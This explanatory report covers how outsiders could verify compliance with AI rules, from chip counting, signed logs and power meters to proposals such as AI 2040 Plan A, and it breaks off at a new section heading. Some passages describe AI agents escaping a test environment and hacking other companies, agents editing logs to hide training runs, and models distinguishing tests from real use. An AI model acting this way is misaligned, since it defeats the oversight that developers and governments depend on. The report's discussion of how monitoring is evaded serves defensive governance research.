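# Building externally anchored, verifiable AI governance infrastructure before highly capable systems arrive

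## What it means for outsiders to check AI development

AI verification means checking, from outside the organisation that builds or runs an AI system, whether that organisation follows a rule. The rule may come from a treaty, a national law or a company's own published promises, and it might require certain safety tests before a release or cap the size of a training run. Checking is difficult because the evidence is inside data centres whose owners have commercial and sometimes military reasons to restrict access. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, but the field is young for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of research papers from 2023 to 2025 that explicitly studied how to verify frontier AI.

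### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. A training algorithm sets the weights by running an enormous collection of text, images and other data, gathered by the developer, through the network, measuring the mistakes and adjusting the weights a little, many times over. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The next stage, post-training, needs less computation and shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding the answers that the developer wants. Developing a leading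 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training is all the work that creates or changes a model's weights. Inference is the use of finished weights to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer or code that an AI agent writes inside the company that trained it. Inference takes more computation than it used to because newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know little about how companies develop and test their most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally used models as especially obscure.

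Training and inference can run on the same equipment. Many of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The chips must exchange data very fast, so operators pack them close together in racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it away from the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it into the air. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle in Indiana, had capacity for about 1,037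 megawatts of computing equipment in November. A thousand megawatts would power a little under ten thousand of these Nvidia racks. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

### Why the checking starts with chips

The main inputs to AI development are data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the chips and the calculation they do). Data and algorithms are files, as are the weights of a finished model. Anyone who holds these files can copy them easily and keep the copy almost anywhere. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a body of data.

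The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out the usual case for measuring chips, which are physical objects. Frontier training requires them, and the computation it uses has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are conspicuous, and inspectors can measure how many operations a chip performs per second and how it connects to other chips. An exporter can refuse to ship a chip, whereas nobody can recall a leaked file. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so its output is an obvious place to start counting. Electricity use can also be traced, but Baker and colleagues prefer to account for compute because electricity has so many other uses.

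A chip count also helps a state prove negative claims, such as that it has no secret laboratory. These are harder to prove than positive claims, and a ban on some kind of training requires such proof. Harack and colleagues point out that a known, finite total narrows the problem, since the more chips the state can show are doing permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else. Suppose that a country owns one million chips and that a banned training run would need 50,000 of them for three months. If outsiders can account for 97% of the country's chip time, the equivalent of 30,000 chips remains, enough to finish the run in five months. At 99.5%, the equivalent of 5,000 chips remains, and the run would take two and a half years. This calculation depends on an accurate total, which secret chip production would undermine, as Harack and colleagues concede. Better algorithms would also reduce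 the number of chips that the banned run needs.

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about AI data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, building permits and satellite images. Where it does not know the number of chips, it infers the power supply from the visible cooling equipment, and it estimates that about 80% of these figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported coverage of 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By late November, the list had grown to 96 sites. Much of the remaining compute is presumably in smaller facilities, which are harder to find.

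Satellite images show almost nothing about how the owner of a data centre uses its chips. The owner can use the same hall to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and the cooling towers will look the same. Epoch AI says it often does not know for sure who is using the compute in a finished data centre, let alone for what.

### Prover and verifier

Harack and colleagues define verification of agreements between states as any process that lets the members assess each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat verification as a matter of degree. In their account, a verification mechanism gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification cannot provide certainty. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz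 told legislators considering the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", but he thought the treaty's successive layers of procedure were good enough.

In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party that must show it follows a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. A company may be the prover and a regulator the verifier. Under a treaty between, say, the United States and China, each government would answer for the companies on its territory and would be both prover and verifier. The prover normally begins with a declaration of the chips it holds and the work they did. The verifier then has to establish that the declaration is true and complete.

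Evidence is externally anchored when the prover cannot produce or alter it alone. A reading from a power meter that both sides have inspected and sealed would qualify, but a reading that the company types into a spreadsheet would not, even if the number is right. Anchored evidence is as useful to an honest prover as to a suspicious verifier, because without it a rival cannot tell whether the prover is lying.

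### One claim, three kinds of evidence

When a company says it tested a model before release, the weakest evidence is its own statement, however long and detailed. Readers can check the statement for contradictions, and a company that lies risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. But readers cannot tell whether the company tested the model that customers now use, or whether it left out bad results. Competitors have some reason to doubt such statements. Baker and colleagues collect press reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading AI companies fell short of their commitments to invest in safety or rushed products to market.

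An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to flatter a model, but the value of its report depends on what it was able to examine. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect the weights, the algorithms or the training data. The auditor then has to take the company's word for which model is answering. Scher and Thiergart count this among the main difficulties of any evaluation between states. The auditor's financial incentives are a further problem. In the leading proposals for private oversight, the state licenses verification organisations that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to that arrangement and argues instead for compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer loses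 its own capital if it misjudges the risk.

A record that the company could not have altered would be stronger evidence. Such a record is usually made with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, such as a model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights, so the company can share it without revealing the model. The scheme that Harack and colleagues describe would apply to the testing claim roughly as follows. While the tests run, the hardware produces commitments to the weights, the test code and the results, and the verifier stores these with the date. After release, the hardware that serves customers produces a commitment to the weights in use. If the two strings for the weights match, the model on sale is the one that was tested, and the stored date shows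 whether the tests came before the release. A verifier who wants more detail can ask for the files themselves, inside a secure data centre that both sides oversee. There, the verifier uses the strings to confirm that the files are the originals, and a program that both sides have read examines the files and releases only the verdict.

A company that calculated the strings unsupervised could commit to a decoy model, creating a false record that could not be altered. The verifier therefore needs a reason to trust the hardware, such as security features inside the chips or separate devices on the network that both sides have inspected. Part of this already works. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. Harack believes that AI companies and oversight bodies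 could use the approach at scale today for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a serious attack by a state such as the United States or China.

Even a flawless record would show only that these tests ran on this model at that time, and the tests might still be poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's performance or risks in real use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

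### Highly capable systems and the case for building early

In this debate, a highly capable system is one that could do most of the work of AI research, or that could cause harm on a national scale if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. People disagree about where to draw the line. The think tank IFP is mainly concerned with the automation of AI research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses a moving standard that covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of the day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and Baker and colleagues set theirs by scale of use, at thousands of high-end chips over several months. Limits on computation are easier to check from outside, but they become outdated as better algorithms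 get more ability from the same chips. A limit on ability keeps its meaning, but verifying it depends on tests. The research threshold is not obviously far off. Although writing code is only part of research, AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic.

The argument for building verification tools before highly capable systems arrive is that rivals need them in order to trust mutual restraint, and that they take years to build and install. Harack and colleagues compare the rivals' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each fears holding back while the other does not. Restraint becomes possible when each can detect the other's cheating and respond to it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies,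 by IFP's count, signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI research. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a slowdown would have to be collective, and that each participant would need a way to verify that all the others were complying. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years to never for verification hardware that would satisfy rival states. Governments that wait for an alarming system before they start would have to negotiate without these tools. The lack of verification has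 held up a treaty before, since states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved that problem, which took decades.

As of December 2026, the companies that make the most capable AI systems still do most of the checking themselves, with help from outsiders they mostly admit voluntarily. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to make parts of it compulsory. The US government has since intervened more forcefully, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that it had been restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them with few rules and little transparency. Independent verification has some political support. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the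 idea, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan draft in Congress as converging on it. The public still tends to learn what happens inside AI companies from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

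## Properties that verifiable and enforceable rules require

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company owns a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. The chips work at 40% of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the cap in about 29 days. If the verifier overlooks 1% of the cluster, those 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the cap.

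Under a cap like this, the verifier has eight years to notice a small omission, assuming that the chip count is right, the records are true, better algorithms don't make the cap obsolete, and somebody acts when the monitors find something. A verification scheme needs properties that guard against the failure of each assumption.

### Evidence that the prover cannot shape

Existing rules mostly depend on the prover's honesty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the EU has no independent technical means of measuring that number. A company that trained for 40 days on the cluster in the example could report 25 days, and the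 regulator would have nothing to check the report against.

The evidence should not depend on the AI system either. Agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test environment might edit the logging software to hide a training run from the company running them, which would then report in good faith that nothing had happened. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might have to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though people could remove this behaviour. A report from such a system would be a useful tip, but a verifier could not treat the absence of a report as evidence of compliance.

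An independent instrument is of little use if the prover can tamper with it. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification. Ansari therefore argues that nobody should expect governance hardware to be tamper-proof, and that it should instead be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. This lower standard is enough against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which cheats only when it expects to get away with it, but it would not stop a state that no longer minded being caught.

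### Coverage and error rates

The verifier also has to know about all the chips that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site of 10,000 would reach the cap in the example in about 290 days, and one of 100,000 in about 29. The figure of eight years assumes that only 1% of one cluster is unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run could also be split across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

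Nobody can check every record of a large data centre, so verifiers check a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would make a cryptographic commitment to everything that enters or leaves a data centre, after which the verifier could demand to check any record. If one record in a thousand is false, the probability that 3,200 random checks all miss the false records is 0.999^3200, or about 4%. The checks would therefore find at least one false record about 96% of the time, however large the data centre is. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the same number of checks would find one only about 27% of the time. Sampling records also cannot detect a computation that left no record.

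False alarms get less attention than missed violations. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would lead a verifier to mistake other work for AI training. Classifiers that combine power use with network traffic and other signals have identified training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated. If a verifier monitors 1,000 lawful workloads a month and wrongly flags 5% of them, it will raise 50 false alarms, and a real violation would be hard to pick out among them. Governments would soon ignore the alarms or falsely accuse each other of cheating.

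### Rules that last and lead to action

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After a year of progress at the slower rate, the 1,000 overlooked chips would need 2.6 years to train a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model. At the faster rate, they would need 48 days, and the run would stay far below the cap. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, which would then cover ever smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme can hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee frontier AI so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

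A finding also has to lead to a consequence in time to limit the damage. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to inspect based on "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. The breakout time in the example is 29 days, so an inspector who came every three months could find a finished model, and by then the damage would be hard to undo. Barnett points out that the weights of the top open models total only about a terabyte, so a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy even if it had. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may also run on only a few.

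Early evidence of a violation is likely to be ambiguous, however, and a treaty would be hard to use if the only options were to impose sanctions or do nothing. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, as arms-control treaties have done through standing consultative commissions. It could then investigate the suspicious site more intensively and, if necessary, use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Partial penalties would discourage a state from dividing one serious violation into many doubtful ones.

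The same powers could be abused. Some proposals would build chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. Ansari sees the main objection as political, because whoever controlled the licences would have leverage over every country that relied on the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, or letting the verifier see which licences a state issues to its own chips but not block them. They also focus on large-scale computing, so personal computers and small research clusters would be unaffected.

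### Baker and colleagues' four checks and six layers

To see whether a set of methods covers every way of cheating, Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI this gives four checks:

- Declared uses of compute are accurate, meaning that the prover ran the computations it says it ran.
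- Declared uses comply with the rule.
- Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation is possible. The whole scheme is about as weak as the weakest of them, because a sensible violator will cheat where detection is least likely. A verifier with a 95% chance of catching a false record and a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster has roughly a 30% chance of catching a determined violator. A violator could also combine small violations, for example by taking half the compute from a declared cluster and half from a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below that of the overall rule. Narrower rules need fewer checks. A limit on how many chips a state may own requires only a search for undeclared clusters, since it does not matter what the chips are used for.

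Baker and colleagues identify six "layers", each of which could in principle carry out all four checks:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps, which record data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

They treat satellite images as a supplement, because a state could clearly evade them.

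Several layers of verification are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 30% of violations independently, all three miss the same violation in 2.7% of cases. If all three rely on the same compromised chip, they may fail together, leaving the miss rate at 30%. The layers can also protect one another. A state trying to defeat its chips' security features would need people to find flaws or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal the effort. AI projects can involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. However, automation may reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

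The six layers probably provide fewer than six independent chances of detection. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies all at once. Network taps and analog sensors would both send their data to secure computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could affect both. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that states could circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research and testing is done. Extra layers also add false alarms. If three independent layers each raise a false alarm in 5% of cases, at least one will do so in about 14% of cases.

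### Secrets and negative claims

Harack and colleagues designed their verification schemes to work under four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve so fast that the same compute yields far more capable models. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to apply detailed rules even to that work. Under the first two assumptions, the verifier has to watch more hardware. Under the other two, some of that hardware is in places that states least want outsiders to see.

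Inspection can make a state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and describe how it has damaged earlier arms control efforts. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would have required collecting information about civilian biotechnology, potentially including trade secrets. With AI, even the location of a military data centre may be secret.

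The tradeoff is less severe when the verifier learns only what it needs to know. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would send the verifier only commitments, and the company would receive a copy of every signal so it could confirm that nothing else had leaked. The company must also be unable to smuggle out the results of a forbidden computation, for example by varying the timing of its messages. But a verifier that receives so little information has less evidence when a result is unclear. Baker and colleagues propose more intrusive steps that could end with inspectors reading a company's code, which gives up confidentiality to settle the doubt.

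Negative claims make the conflict worse, because proving that no secret project exists means accounting for every place where one could be. Barnett notes that even an honest state with no AI chips on its military bases cannot show this without letting its rivals look. A ban on certain kinds of research is even harder to verify, because research has no equivalent of a finite number of chips to count. Yet Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including some aimed at covert projects. Barnett is somewhat hopeful because relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, and a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

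### A verified rule may not make AI safe

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their framework checks only technical rules. A verifier could be certain that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, or scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, and still not know whether the model is safe. Experts also disagree on where to set a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, in which the limit above which training would be illegal ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

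Ansari describes four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get around a compute threshold. A developer can improve an existing model with additional training that stays below the threshold, or transfer abilities from a larger model to a new one. The developer can also enlarge a model after its initial training, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A verifier that measured only the size of individual training runs could find every run below the threshold while the models became more dangerous.

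A rule based on test results would address the real concern more directly, but Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds that governments review regularly. Much of the equipment could stay the same when the rules change, because most of the work is establishing which models, data and code a developer used. Once inspectors know that, they can run better tests as researchers invent them.

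### A self-report, a signed log and an independent meter

Suppose the company in the example says that for the past month it used its 100,000 chips only to answer customers' questions. As evidence, it could offer a written report, a log that the chips sign automatically, or readings from a power meter that both sides have inspected and sealed.

| Property | Self-report | Signed log | Independent meter |
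|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the prover and its AI | No | Only if neither can obtain the signing key or alter the logging software | Yes |
| Covers all relevant compute | Only what the company declares | Only chips that keep a log | Only sites with a meter |
| Few missed violations and false alarms | Misses any lie that is consistent | Accurate for logged work, blind to the rest | Detects large discrepancies, but cannot tell training from similar work |
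| Resists tampering | No | Later changes are detectable, false entries at the source may not be | Seals and inspections reveal interference |
| Protects secrets | Yes | Yes, if only commitments leave the site | Mostly, since power use reveals little |
| Survives better algorithms | No | Yes, if it identifies the models, so that inspectors can test them later | No, since it measures activity and not ability |
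| Allows a timely consequence | Rarely | Yes, if the verifier receives it continuously | Yes, during the run |
| Limits the verifier's power | Yes | Depends on who controls the keys | Yes, if it can only measure |

The log and the meter are more useful together, because the log describes the work and the meter roughly measures how much work the chips did. If inspectors re-run a sample of the logged work and find that it should have occupied only 60,000 chips, but the meter shows all 100,000 running hard, 40,000 chips are unaccounted for. Those chips could reach the cap in about 72 days. If the comparison is accurate to within 2%, the company can hide at most 2,000 chips, which would take about four years to reach the cap.

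That would be good enough for this cap with today's algorithms. After one year of progress at the fastest rate Barnett cites, the same 2,000 chips could train a model as capable as the banned one in about 24 days. Neither instrument would detect a second cluster in another building. Both would also be useless unless the treaty specified who acts on a discrepancy, how quickly and within what limits.

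## The main views on what to build first

Most supporters of verification eventually want logs, meters, auditors and a treaty, but they disagree about which should come first. Critics doubt that governments should depend on such a system at all. The debate became more practical on July 28, 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asks the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

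SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that evening, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools that could slow development if that ever became necessary, rather than for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, becoming the first frontier company to do so explicitly, according to Axios.

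The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. This argument leaves open what the groundwork should be.

### Verification hardware first

Harack and colleagues start from what governments would agree to. Rivals will accept only limits they can check, so better verification makes new agreements possible. Towards the end of the Cold War, new methods of checking missiles made more deals realistic, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a joint AI project, but they could not yet verify limits on what a data centre computes. On this view, equipment that can check those limits should be built first.

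Harack and colleagues put more hope in devices outside the AI chips than in new features inside them. New features would probably need help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's total. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not rule out a hidden function. A separate device on the data centre's network can be simpler. An older factory could make it, both sides could inspect it or produce it together, and it might be ready after several months of concentrated work. The cost of installing such devices everywhere, and the time it would take, are still unclear.

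Lawfare argues that cryptographic checks would also protect secrets better than human inspectors can, because a rival would see only the results. Amodo, the engineering firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, has an obvious interest in the matter. It is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips that records the traffic between machines and reruns computations to see whether the results match.

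The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very powerful AI, also wants verification, but to enforce a much stricter rule. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until developers can build it safely. The team concedes that verification might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it considers a race to build superintelligence more dangerous.

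All of this assumes that the lack of verification is a major reason governments don't agree. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls verification "indispensable" to any agreement to slow AI development. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean verification would be enough. Harack and colleagues admit that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. They argue for building the equipment now because having it ready would make an agreement cheaper and less risky if governments came to want one.

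### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more detailed design, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It presents Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

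Plan A is a year-by-year story. Its premise, as a contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, is that the US government makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart it when they have reason to. In the late 2020s, the US foresees an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems faster and faster. It proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it has similar fears and because it is behind and would gain from rules that keep the two countries level.

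The two governments do not trust each other, so they begin with the chips:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. The few companies that design and make them may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5%.
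3. They move all these chips, old and new, to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's sites. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

Rodriguez and Kokotajlo (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, set out the rules that would follow. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others could check what it was doing. The rules would forbid a rapid intelligence explosion but allow slower progress, under a limit on AI ability that both countries would raise together. Companies would publish their research methods but keep their customers' conversations private. Publication would make dangerous practices easier to spot and let other companies catch up, so that no single project got far ahead.

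The plan also tries to make progress reversible, because chips accumulate during a slowdown and a renewed race would use all of them if the deal collapsed. Each side gets the means to shut down or destroy the data centres the other builds under the agreement. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without bombing the other's home territory.

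Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Politics is a much bigger obstacle than money, and the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, but he considers every alternative worse.

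Plan A's obvious technical weakness is undetected chips. The project estimates that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal (an 80% confidence interval, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*), though team members had different intuitions about this range. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that a hidden programme with 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and they spread to secret projects more easily than chips do. Plan A therefore restricts progress in algorithms and lets the licensed data centres grow.

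The plan needs both governments to fear an uncontrolled race more than they dislike a tie. Accepting a tie is a smaller sacrifice for China, which is behind, than for the United States, which would give up its lead.

### Domestic institutions first

In Plan A, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Washington can take the first step without anyone else's consent. The AI Futures Project believes the government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, for instance by making them use all their chips to serve customers. A rule that companies could tolerate for longer might reserve 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. A company with the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example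 would then have 5,000 chips left for making its models more capable.

Such a rule is much easier to check domestically. A company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its data centres to deceive its own government, and any employee who knows about a violation might report it. AI Futures Project therefore thinks auditors with about as much access as employees would be enough, provided the government enforced the rules. Other proposals would have licensed private auditors certify developers, as Fathom advocates, or require companies to disclose more about their models and incidents.

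Some registration already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes requirements that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers have to identify their customers, certify the customers' physical security and submit chips to an outside laboratory to confirm their performance, none of which required new technology.

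Domestic rules could also help prepare for a treaty. Auditors would learn which figures companies can manipulate, and a regulator that had to confirm the 70% figure every month would soon want better instruments than interviews and spreadsheets. Hardware firms would then have a customer before any treaty existed. Two months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course for the two countries. The AI Futures Project likewise hopes that China might introduce similar rules without a treaty, because China also wants AI development to be safe.

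The obvious objection is that China would use the time to overtake the United States. The project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese developers would need around a year to catch up if American ones stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Slowing the United States would therefore slow China too, and Washington could speed up again if it were about to lose the lead. The case for starting at home depends most on this estimate of a year. If Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models to copy, they would catch up in closer to four to eight months. Even on the project's figures, domestic rules would gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement might gain decades.

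### Inspectors and shutdowns first

Some advocates of a slowdown think it would be a mistake to wait for special hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would walk around the data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so much of the evidence already exists. Inspectors could use it to look for violations of fairly detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do research on their own. They could also compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared data centres to look for secret projects.

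This gives up much of the secrecy that verification hardware would protect. AI Frontiers argues that little secrecy is left, because researchers change jobs and publish their work, spies can bribe or coerce employees, and hackers can get in through the network or the hardware supply chain. A country that tried to race ahead would lose its secrets to its rival anyway. The article also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. During the slowdown, engineers could build less intrusive tools.

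However, the inspectors would rely heavily on the company's own monitoring systems, and a state that wanted to cheat could alter what those systems record. Visits and interviews reduce that risk, but Harack and colleagues doubt that personnel-based verification is secure and reliable enough to support an agreement on its own. They agree that governments could set it up comparatively quickly and run it alongside other methods. The proposal depends on whether the US and Chinese governments would each let the other read the internal messages of its most valuable companies.

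If they would not, a cruder option is to switch machines off. Inspectors can see that a data centre is idle without reading anyone's code. The AI Futures Project warns that countries which agreed to pause without preparing might each have to shut down the large majority of their AI chips for a time. Suppose a country has a million such chips and uses 700,000 of them to serve customers. If inspectors cannot tell customer service from training, nearly all of the million may have to stop. Once inspectors can tell the difference, the country can switch the 700,000 back on. A government that had already closed its data centres would therefore have a strong reason to pay for verification tools, because they would allow the centres to reopen.

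Others want the restrictions to last much longer. In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, one commenter argued for a blanket ban on creating new models, because researchers might discover an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would not prevent. The AI Futures Project included a longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one of the authors conceded that it might be better than Plan A.

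### Reasons not to build it, or not to rely on it

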